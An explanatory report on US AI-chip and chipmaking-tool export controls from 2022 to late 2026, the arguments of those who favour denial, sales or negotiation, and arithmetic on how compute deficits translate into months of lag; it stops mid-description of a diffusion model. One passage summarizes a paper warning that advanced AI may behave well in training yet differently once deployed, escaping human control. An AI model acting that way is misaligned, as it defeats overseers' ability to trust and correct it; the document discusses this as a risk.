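# Semiconductor export controls and the AI race: when they work and when they backfire

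## The controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the machines that make them. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known American example, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese one. In large numbers, these chips provide compute, the computing power a company needs to train, run and experiment with models. The restrictions are export controls, which means a seller needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, before shipping a listed product to a listed destination, and BIS can refuse to grant one.

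The Biden administration wrote the first rules and kept tightening them until its last week in office. The second Trump administration has dropped one of those rules, stopped and restarted sales of one chip, opened the way for sales of a much better one, and in November 2026 moved against Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Supporters think the controls hold back a rival's AI, while opponents think they mainly lead China to learn to do without American suppliers, and both could be right at different times.

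### Why a few governments can control these goods

An export control achieves little if the buyer can turn to another seller, but AI chips have few sellers. Nvidia and a handful of other American companies design most of the world's leading accelerators, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. These accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Without HBM, a leading chip runs far below its potential because data reaches the processor too slowly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM.

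Chipmaking tools come from an even smaller group. A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project a pattern of light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. The most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers, while the newer extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. Its only serious competitor in advanced DUV is Nikon, in Japan. A factory can still make very fine patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure costs money and can introduce errors, so fewer of the finished chips work. For other steps, such as etching and inspection, factories depend heavily on three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and on Tokyo Electron in Japan.

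BIS applies US export controls to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or tools, and all advanced factories use some of these. To restrict sales by ASML and the Japanese toolmakers, the US has relied partly on this rule and partly on persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls.

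Chip controls take effect as soon as shipments stop, leaving Chinese buyers with less compute that year than they would have had. They also give those buyers a reason to order from Huawei. Tool controls limit how many chips China's own factories can make in later years, and how good those chips are, without affecting this year's supply of foreign chips. The two complement each other because chip controls push Chinese demand toward domestic producers, while tool controls make it hard for those producers to meet it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) fits both categories, since it is a finished product for its Korean makers and an essential input for Huawei.

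### From the first rule to the memory controls, 2022 to 2024

BIS issued the first rule, which covered both chips and chipmaking tools, on October 7, 2022. The rule added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the BIS control list and required licenses for goods bound for supercomputers or chip production in China. It also widened the foreign direct product rule so that a factory in Taiwan could not fill orders that an American exporter had to refuse (BIS 2022).

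The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia then slowed the links, left the processors as they were, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped link speed from the test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The new threshold was 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their area. An H100 scores about 15,800. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes two further changes. Exporters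 had to notify BIS before selling certain chips just under the threshold. A worldwide license requirement also applied based on where the buyer was headquartered, not where the chips were delivered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore now needed the same license as its parent.

Nvidia responded with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. Its TPP is roughly 2,400, about 15 percent of the H100's, but its memory is faster. The H20 is therefore weak for training models but rather good for running them.

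Memory was therefore an obvious next target. In December 2024 BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which restricted HBM itself, added more kinds of chipmaking tools to the controls, and extended the foreign direct product rule to tools made outside the United States. Until then Chinese chip designers had been able to buy HBM from Korean suppliers. HBM could still go to China if it was already packaged with a permitted processor, as in the H20.

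### Reversals, 2025 to early 2026

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier rules had targeted China and other countries of concern, but this one required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with some exceptions. The widest exceptions were for 18 allies and partners, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Most other countries received allocations, and BIS told exporters in its guidance that it would count approved chips against the host country's total, measured in total processing performance (TPP). The rule also contained the first control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It applied to certain advanced models whose developers had not published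 the weights.

BIS never enforced these requirements. Most were to apply from May 15, 2025, and on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the decision to protests from industry and US partners. The announcement left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming that chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed a license. As Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes, that requirement dated from November 2023 and had never lapsed.

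In April 2025 the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip in China, which stopped sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to talks with Beijing over rare-earth magnets, whose supply China had restricted. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

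The United States made a second concession that autumn. In September 2025, BIS had extended the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) paused that extension for a year starting November 10, days after the White House had listed this among the American commitments in a trade deal with China.

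The largest relaxation came on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than either. BIS put the decision into law on January 15, 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still needed a license, but BIS would now judge their applications case by case instead of presuming that it would deny them.

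The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 fits with room to spare, AMD's MI325X fits narrowly, and Nvidia's later Blackwell B200 exceeds both limits. BIS attached conditions meant to keep American buyers ahead in the queue:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product.
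- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each batch before it leaves.
- The Chinese customer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in third countries, so on paper the same company had a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Singapore.

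How many chips actually moved is a separate matter from what the rules allowed, as is the reception they got from Beijing.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Throughout these changes, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting required no license because nothing physical crossed a border. It was the main legal form of leakage, meaning restricted compute that reaches Chinese users despite the controls, through smuggling, renting abroad or gaps in the rules.

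BIS moved to narrow that route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It released the text on November 16, 2026, though its press release is dated November 15. The rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the comment period, which runs until January 19, 2027. The 90-day deadline in press reports applies only to data centers that were already serving Chinese companies on a significant scale before publication. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or, in the words of the rule, "face future export restrictions."

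The central provision requires a license for advanced chips when the seller knows they will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across a single data center or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses any mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same peak performance. The threshold is fairly low, at a little over a third of the cluster that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. That cluster had 2,048 H800s, which have the same peak performance as H100s.

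A data center operator that bought its chips for other customers also needs a license once it begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. The rule is not a ban, because BIS will review applications case by case. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what a customer sees next. The exemption matters to firms such as ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, whose business depends on these systems. To enforce it, inspectors must distinguish recommender systems from other computing on the same hardware.

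The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely points of diversion, unless the recipient is an American-owned company and the exporter files reports. It gives chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a designer in certain countries is not a restricted AI chip. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

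Readers disagree about whether the November rule loosened or tightened controls. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter article (Gayed, 2026), presented it as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in technology policy. That seems wrong, because the repeal removed requirements that BIS had never enforced, while the data-center and five-country license requirements were new and took effect immediately. For a Chinese company renting compute in Malaysia, the rule tightened controls by an amount that will depend on how many licenses BIS grants.

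### What officials said the controls were for

The official reasons given in 2022 were mainly military. The press release for the first rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described the targets as high-end chips "used in military applications", and in the rule itself BIS cited weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. The Biden administration also had a broader aim from the beginning, which it expressed outside the legal text. Three weeks before the rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that being a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible."

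By January 2026 that broader aim had entered the legal text as a reason to relax controls. BIS called the H200 change necessary to secure the benefits of US leadership in AI. The November rule combined the two arguments. BIS wrote of denying Chinese companies the means to train advanced models, then listed the military and intelligence uses such models could serve, from weapons development to cyber-espionage and disinformation. (Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "AI".) John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race."

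The government treated access to American technology as something to trade in the H20 licenses, the suspension of the ownership rule and the revenue shares. Officials' statements about these actions also reflected bargaining, which is much less evident in the rules' stated purposes.

These aims need different tests. A weapons laboratory may need far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model, so a control that lets a modest number of chips through can fail to achieve the military aim of 2022 and still preserve a lead in AI. A government benefits from a control held for bargaining when it trades the control away, but doing so may shorten the lead that the control was protecting.

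### What it means to depend on the structure of the race

Chip controls reduce China's access to chips, but their effect on its competition with the United States depends on factors that BIS does not determine: which inputs drive AI progress, how long a lead lasts, how quickly a follower can imitate, and how the rivals respond to each other. Together these factors make up the race structure.

Suppose a control halves the compute available to Chinese developers for three years. If progress depends mostly on compute, and the first country to reach some capability gains a lasting advantage from it, those three years could decide the AI race. But if Chinese developers can copy the leader's methods within months, and Huawei uses its protected home market to build a complete supply chain, then with the same control the United States gives up its Chinese customers for a short delay and may face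 a stronger competitor afterward.

The case for the controls as a way to keep a lead rests on four assumptions about the race:

1. Compute sets the pace. Developers with more of it progress faster, and better methods cannot make up for most of a shortage.
2. Leads last. The follower's lag, meaning how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now, stays large enough for the leader to make use of it. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results through publication, hiring, imitation or theft, does not quickly erase it.
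3. Indigenization is slow. China takes so long to replace foreign chips, memory and tools with its own that the compute it loses in the early years outweighs whatever a stronger domestic industry adds later.
4. The rival's response is mild. Beijing does not retaliate in ways that cost the United States and its allies more than the controls gain them, or that make the race itself more dangerous.

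## Three views of the controls and the race each assumes

People who argue about chip controls fall into roughly three groups, which disagree over which of these four assumptions hold. One wants to deny China advanced AI chips so that the United States keeps its lead. Another wants to sell China the chips so that Chinese developers keep depending on American hardware and Huawei does not get the Chinese market to itself. A third thinks the race itself is the greatest danger and wants Washington and Beijing to negotiate.

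Denial has support in both American parties. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of raising his company's profits at the expense of national security. Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Trump administration's policy mixes denial with sales.

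### Deny China the chips

The best-known argument for denial came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers. In January 2025, DeepSeek had just released models that came close to the best American ones at lower cost, and many people asked whether the controls had failed. Amodei answered in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more than before. His case rests on five premises. Four are assumptions about the race, marked "race", and one is a judgment about values.

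1. More compute makes better models, and gains in efficiency do not change that (race). Suppose a $1 million model can solve 20 percent of important coding tasks and a $10 million model 40 percent. A discovery that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the better model to $5 million. Amodei argues that companies will not pocket the saving. They will spend the full $10 million, or more, on a model that is better still.
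2. Powerful AI is near (race). Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars.
3. China cannot get millions of chips unless the United States lets it (race). Its own chips will not compete "any time soon," and although smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, they would struggle to hide $100 billion.
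4. A lead can last (race). If only the United States and its allies have powerful AI, they can use it to build better AI, so that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." If China gets the chips too, it may put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead even from a tie.
5. It would be worse for an authoritarian government to hold this power (values). Amodei writes that the aim is to prevent military dominance, and that everyone should have the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

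The period in which Amodei predicted powerful AI would arrive is nearly half over, and he now expects it slightly later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, in which he wrote that if progress keeps its pace, "it cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. Semafor's summary of the essay reported that he thought world-transforming AI could be two years away and that he still wanted chip controls. A delay of a year or so barely weakens the case for denial, but a delay of ten years would weaken it greatly, because the third premise holds only while China's own chips are scarce and inferior.

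Even a short lead may be worth having. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Huang, using the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Patel said that because Anthropic developed such a model first, it could hold the model back for a month while American companies used it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. If a Chinese developer had been first, those companies would have had no such warning. Patel added that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand, and that the number a country can run depends on its chips. This point does not depend on a lasting American lead in models. Even if China copied every American model within weeks, it would need hardware to run the copies.

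*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, answers five common objections to the controls. One is that they push China to build its own chip industry. FDD replies that Beijing began that effort years before the controls, setting up a national chip fund in 2014 and writing self-sufficiency into its industrial plans in 2015. The controls could still have sped it up. FDD's better argument is that China cannot yet reliably make the lithography tools, high-bandwidth memory and design software it needs, so stronger motivation does not get it a chip industry much sooner.

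FDD cites the same history to argue that sales would not keep China dependent. It expects a government bent on self-reliance to buy American chips only as long as it needs them, and writes that "Beijing will pocket any export control relaxation." The two replies are compatible, but if Beijing will replace American chips whatever Washington does, then denying it those chips can only delay its progress.

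Two more of FDD's replies depend on what counts as success. FDD answers the objection that Chinese companies have built strong models anyway by saying that the controls were meant to "slow, shrink, and degrade" their progress, and that Chinese founders themselves name chips as their main constraint. In response to the claim that smuggling makes the controls useless, FDD argues that a black market with large markups shows real scarcity, and that small, mixed batches of chips without warranties make poor training clusters. Both replies are sensible but hard to disprove, since almost any Chinese progress short of parity would fit them, and how long the delay lasts matters more than whether there is one. FDD's fifth reply addresses the worry that controls keep American AI from spreading abroad, and there it can point to the worldwide reach of American cloud and AI companies.

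Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) judges the controls on chipmaking tools by how many advanced chips China can make. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), quotes him as saying that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was making 7-nanometer-generation chips by July 2022, before the first rule and without any EUV machines. The controls could not take that ability away, but he says they "dramatically constrained" SMIC's plans to produce such chips in large numbers. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the State Department and the National Security Council, holds a stronger version of this view. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that AI chips differ from the other industries in which China has replaced foreign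 suppliers.

### Sell chips and keep China dependent

Huang has argued for sales more often than anyone, and Nvidia has the most to gain from them. In May 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said that losing the H20 had already forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion and walk away from $15 billion in sales. His interest in the answer does not make his argument wrong, any more than Amodei's does. That interview and his exchange with Patel a year later yield these premises:

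1. China will have enough compute for powerful AI with or without Nvidia (race). "They have plenty of compute already," Huang told Patel. Where Chinese chips are weaker, companies can link more of them together and run them on China's abundant electricity.
2. Better algorithms matter more than better hardware (race). Huang credits most past advances to them, and he says that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese.
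3. Developers stay with the platform they know (race). The more Nvidia chips are in use, the more developers write software for them, which makes the chips more useful and sells more of them. If Nvidia leaves China, the same loop starts working for Huawei. Chinese companies then tune their models to Huawei's chips, and as those models spread to other countries the chips follow. Huang called this "a horrible outcome for our nation."
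4. Chinese revenue makes American companies stronger (race). It brings profit and scale, which pay for the next generation of chips.
5. Leading in AI means leading in every part of the industry (aims). Huang describes AI as "a five-layer cake," with energy at the bottom and applications at the top, and objects to giving up the market for chips in order to protect the companies that make models.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, defended the H20 sales on similar grounds, arguing that a weaker Nvidia chip would keep Huawei from dominating the Chinese market.

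Patel spent much of the interview asking why Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips if Chinese chips are good enough. Huang answered that Nvidia's chips are better, largely because they are easier to program, and that people who cannot get the better product take the one they can get. *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (Smith, 2026) found this incoherent and asked why AI companies would pay Nvidia's prices if they could do as well by wiring together cheap, older chips. This is a serious objection to Huang's first premise, but it does not refute the narrower claim that China already has the compute it needs to build dangerous models and that denying it chips only makes those models more expensive. Huang did say that China had passed that threshold. Patel replied that there was no threshold, because every additional chip helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. Huang eventually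 granted that sales would send China compute. "So what?" he said, arguing that the United States would gain more from having Chinese developers on its technology.

Patel also doubted that sales create dependence. He argued that Chinese companies came to dominate the car and phone markets in China even though Tesla and Apple sold excellent products there. Huang replied that programmers cannot leave a computing platform as easily as drivers can change car brands, which takes a day, and he cited the long lives of the x86 and Arm processor designs. Patel pointed out that American companies, including Anthropic, already run their models on several kinds of chip. FDD's prediction depends on Beijing ordering its companies to switch, and none of these examples involves such an order.

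There is some indirect evidence against the revenue premise. ICLE quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as finding that American toolmakers replaced their lost Chinese sales within a few quarters and that their first two years under the controls were among their best ever. Allen notes that parts of the December 2024 rules help Nvidia by hurting its Chinese competitors. But Nvidia could still be stronger with Chinese customers than without them.

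Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and conducted the 2025 interview with Huang, also wants to sell chips to China, but mainly for a different reason. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), he argued that China has left Taiwan alone partly because it needs TSMC's chips. The controls reduce that need, while the American AI boom makes the United States more dependent on TSMC than ever. Thompson therefore proposed letting Chinese companies buy the best Nvidia chips and letting Huawei have its own chips made at TSMC. Huawei would then order less from SMIC and have a less urgent need for SMIC to succeed, and China would again stand to lose its best supplier in a war over Taiwan.

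He paired this with much tighter controls on chipmaking tools. Without them, SMIC could keep improving and the dependence would not last. In his view, the existing approach limited chips while letting China buy all the tools it wanted. He called it "precisely backwards" in the interview with Huang.

Thompson acknowledged that his plan "does, without question, unleash China in terms of AI," and that stricter tool controls would encourage Chinese toolmakers and leave Western ones with less money for research. He called some of his own proposals dangerous, but accepted them because he thought successful denial was dangerous too. If the United States were close to having militarily important AI built on chips from Taiwan, China would have a reason to move against the island sooner. When Trump allowed H200 sales ten months later, Stratechery headlined its response "A Good Decision."

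Thompson is as strict on tools as anyone in the first group. Smith observes that hardly anyone argues for selling EUV machines to China, and that the dispute is almost entirely about finished chips. He adds that this dispute exists only because the tool controls have worked so well. If China could make large numbers of first-rate AI chips, it would hardly matter whether Nvidia was allowed to sell there.

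Huang does not ask for unlimited sales either. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the senators that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. In January, BIS set conditions on H200 exports for much the same purpose. Huang also admitted that until recently he had not understood Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

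### Negotiate, because the race is the danger

Amodei and Huang both want the United States to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that trying to win is the main problem. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most capable people at most mental tasks, and with superintelligence, which would far surpass them. A race to build either, they argue, carries three risks. The United States might lose, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI altogether. Their argument has these premises:

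1. Nobody knows how to guarantee control over AI much more capable than people (technology). Developers can train a system to behave well without knowing why it does so, and it may behave differently once it is in use.
2. Racing makes developers careless (race). "Developing AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier" than doing it safely, so the least cautious competitor has an advantage and the others feel pressure to follow.
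3. Racing makes war more likely (race). It leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis and may tempt weaker states to automate the launch of nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge who is ahead. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, although Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that still looks harmless.
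4. China is not yet set on racing to superintelligence (race). They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." If so, the United States can still avoid provoking one.
5. Each side gains when the other keeps its AI under control (race). During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, because it did not want Soviet weapons going off by accident either.

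Rendall and colleagues rely at several points on Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy whose position is clear from the title of his 2025 essay, *A costly illusion of control: no winners, many losers in U.S.-China AI race*. They cite his warning that an American victory is far from certain and his modest first step of bringing Chinese experts into the existing international forums on AI safety. They also want the United States to publish whatever it learns about controlling AI, even if China offers nothing in return. They are less hopeful about a worldwide ban on superintelligence, because governments might not accept the monitoring it would require and better algorithms will probably let developers eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. That last prediction is also a problem for the first group, because it means that denying chips works only for a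 while.

The paper barely discusses export controls themselves. It mentions the decision to allow H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing, which implies that strict controls count as racing. The danger of racing is a reason not to deny China chips only if denial makes China race harder or makes it less willing to cooperate on safety.

Supporters of denial reply that a large lead lets the leading country slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead "gives us room to maneuver," because the United States could give up part of it to spend more time on safety. Rendall and colleagues raise three objections: an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home, China might attack while it still could, and the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence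 would do what people want. The last objection matters most for chip controls, since a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it chooses to slow down.

People in the other two groups sometimes want negotiations too. When Patel asked about AI-driven cyberattacks, Huang said the solution was to talk with China and its researchers about how people may use the technology. Warren wants to keep American AI out of the Chinese military's hands, and in the same speech she promised to fight for limits on AI development at home. Other supporters of denial would rather not negotiate over chips at all. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* supports having Congress limit how far Trump can loosen the controls, partly because he could then tell Xi he had no power to trade them away.

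### Amodei, Thompson and the question of timing

The first two groups agree on more facts than the tone of the debate suggests. Amodei calls DeepSeek's staff "very talented engineers," and Huang calls China's AI researchers world-class. Both say American chips are better than Chinese ones. Thompson and Huang accept that sales would give Chinese developers more compute. Those developers almost certainly want it, since ICLE quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

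ICLE's brief traces the disagreement to timing, with Amodei and Thompson as its two examples. If AI transforms economies and armies within two or three years, China will have to manage with the chips it has or can buy soon, and denying it chips could matter a great deal. If that takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have deprived American companies of their Chinese customers and given Chinese chipmakers a reason to hurry. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agrees with both predictions. "China will win because of these restrictions long-term," he said, unless AI does something important in the short term. Dwarkesh Patel told Huang almost the same thing. He was sure that China would eventually be able to out-manufacture everybody, but he thought the next few years were the critical ones.

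Some forecasts fall between ICLE's two scenarios. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom the brief also quotes, adds a few years to the dates AI executives give, because they have reasons to be optimistic, and arrives at 2030 or slightly later. On that forecast, the argument over the controls also depends on how many good chips China can make by 2030, and how many of those it would have made without the controls.

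Thompson's position depends less on timing than the brief suggests. His February 2025 proposal is mainly about Taiwan and does not depend on powerful AI being far away. If anything, his worry grows as powerful AI gets closer, because China would have less time to act before the United States had it. Huang would also reject the link to timing. When Dwarkesh Patel told him that the next few years were critical, he replied that this made it more important for the world's models to run on American technology during those years. For Rendall and colleagues, a short timeline leaves less time to learn how to control AI, which makes cooperation more urgent.

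### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values and aims, such as how bad it would be for Beijing to have the best AI, or whether leading in AI includes leading in chips. Evidence will not settle those questions. It can help with the following ones:

1. How much compute have the controls kept from China? FDD calls compute China's binding constraint, while Huang says China has plenty.
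2. Does compute set the pace of progress? Amodei thinks that efficiency gains go into bigger models, and Huang thinks that good algorithms can make up for weaker hardware.
3. How soon will AI be powerful enough for a lead to matter? The dates run from 2026 to the middle of the 2030s or later.
4. How long does a lead last, and does the leader use it to gain security or improve safety? Amodei thinks a temporary lead might become permanent. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would spend its lead on safety.
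5. Do the controls speed up China's chip industry by more than they hold it back? FDD says that Beijing was already committed to self-sufficiency. Huang and Thompson say that the controls gave Huawei both a market and a motive.
6. Would sales keep Chinese developers on American hardware? Huang expects habit and software to hold them there, and FDD expects Beijing to make them leave.
7. How does Beijing respond to denial? Thompson fears for Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues fear that China will join a race it has not yet entered.
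8. Do the controls make agreements on AI harder to reach? Rendall and colleagues expect rivalry to get in the way of cooperation, while Aschenbrenner thought that a strong American lead would help Washington negotiate a safety regime.

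## How the value of a control depends on the shape of the race

Several of these disputes are about quantities, and simple arithmetic shows how much each one matters. A control that puts a rival 20 months behind in one kind of race puts it nine months behind in another, and after enough years the same control can leave the rival with more chips than it would have had without the control. Unless a source is named, the numbers are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

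### How many months a compute deficit is worth

Take two countries whose developers know the same methods, and give one of them ten times as much compute as the other. The quality of their models depends on effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by how much the best current algorithms get out of it. Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of g each year in both countries, and that the follower always has 1/R as much as the leader. If the follower's lag is L years, the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of R over that time, so

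g^L = R, which gives L = ln R / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The lag depends on the speed of progress as well as on the deficit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4), and a tenfold deficit (R = 10) puts the follower about 20 months behind. Suppose that developers also find better algorithms, which make each chip six times as productive every year, and that both countries get them immediately. Then g is 24, and the same deficit puts the follower about 9 months behind.

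Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay that supports the controls, uses the rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. By the formula, this implies a g of about 3 to 10. If AI speeds up AI research, g would rise, and the same advantage would be worth less time than it is now. This complicates the case for denial, which depends on powerful AI arriving soon.

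Because the formula is logarithmic, every doubling of the deficit adds the same amount to the lag, which is six months at g = 4 and less than three at g = 24. Loosening controls has the reverse effect, with each halving of the deficit shortening the lag by that amount. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that allowing exports of one advanced Nvidia chip would cut the American advantage in newly added compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. If that became the ratio of the two countries' total compute, the lag would fall from 20 months to 6 in the slower race and from 9 months to under 3 in the faster one.

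A lead that is shorter in months is not always less valuable. In both races the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, so nine months at the faster rate contain as much progress as 20 months at the slower one. If the two countries' AI systems compete directly, say in attacking and defending networks, the ratio of their effective compute may matter more than the number of months. But some uses of a lead take time no matter how fast AI improves. Companies need weeks to repair the weaknesses that a hacking model finds, and governments need months or years to negotiate. Measuring the lead in months also leaves out how many copies of its AI each country can run, which, as Dwarkesh Patel points out, depends on its chips.

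Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The first is that a given result gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At that rate of decline, a company with a tenth of the original budget could have trained the same classifier about 21 months later. The second is that the developer with the big budget gets a better model for the same money. The spread of old capabilities therefore does not by itself end the leader's advantage, unless there is a ceiling on how good a model can usefully be. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a hundred times more compute would now gain their developers almost nothing.

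Epoch AI, a research organization, has measured an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This is shorter than the lag the formula gives for a tenfold deficit at either speed. One possible reason is that Chinese developers can concentrate their chips on a few models, which makes the deficit for a single large training run smaller than the deficit between the two countries. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one and so gets some of the benefit of the other company's compute without having the chips.

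The formula also exaggerates how much the two sides share. If the follower learned of each algorithm a year late, then at a sixfold yearly improvement its effective deficit would be a factor of 60 instead of 10, and in the faster race its lag would grow from 9 months to over 15. Chip controls and secrecy about methods therefore each add to the lag. The formula doesn't cover what happens when the leader slows down, because it assumes that new methods keep arriving for both sides.

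### A follower that learns from the leader

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published *Agreements Have a Clock* in November 2026. The paper models how long an agreement to pause AI development could last, and it also quantifies the effects of chip controls. In Gan (2026), the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Its research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap between the two countries each month, so it slows as the follower catches up.

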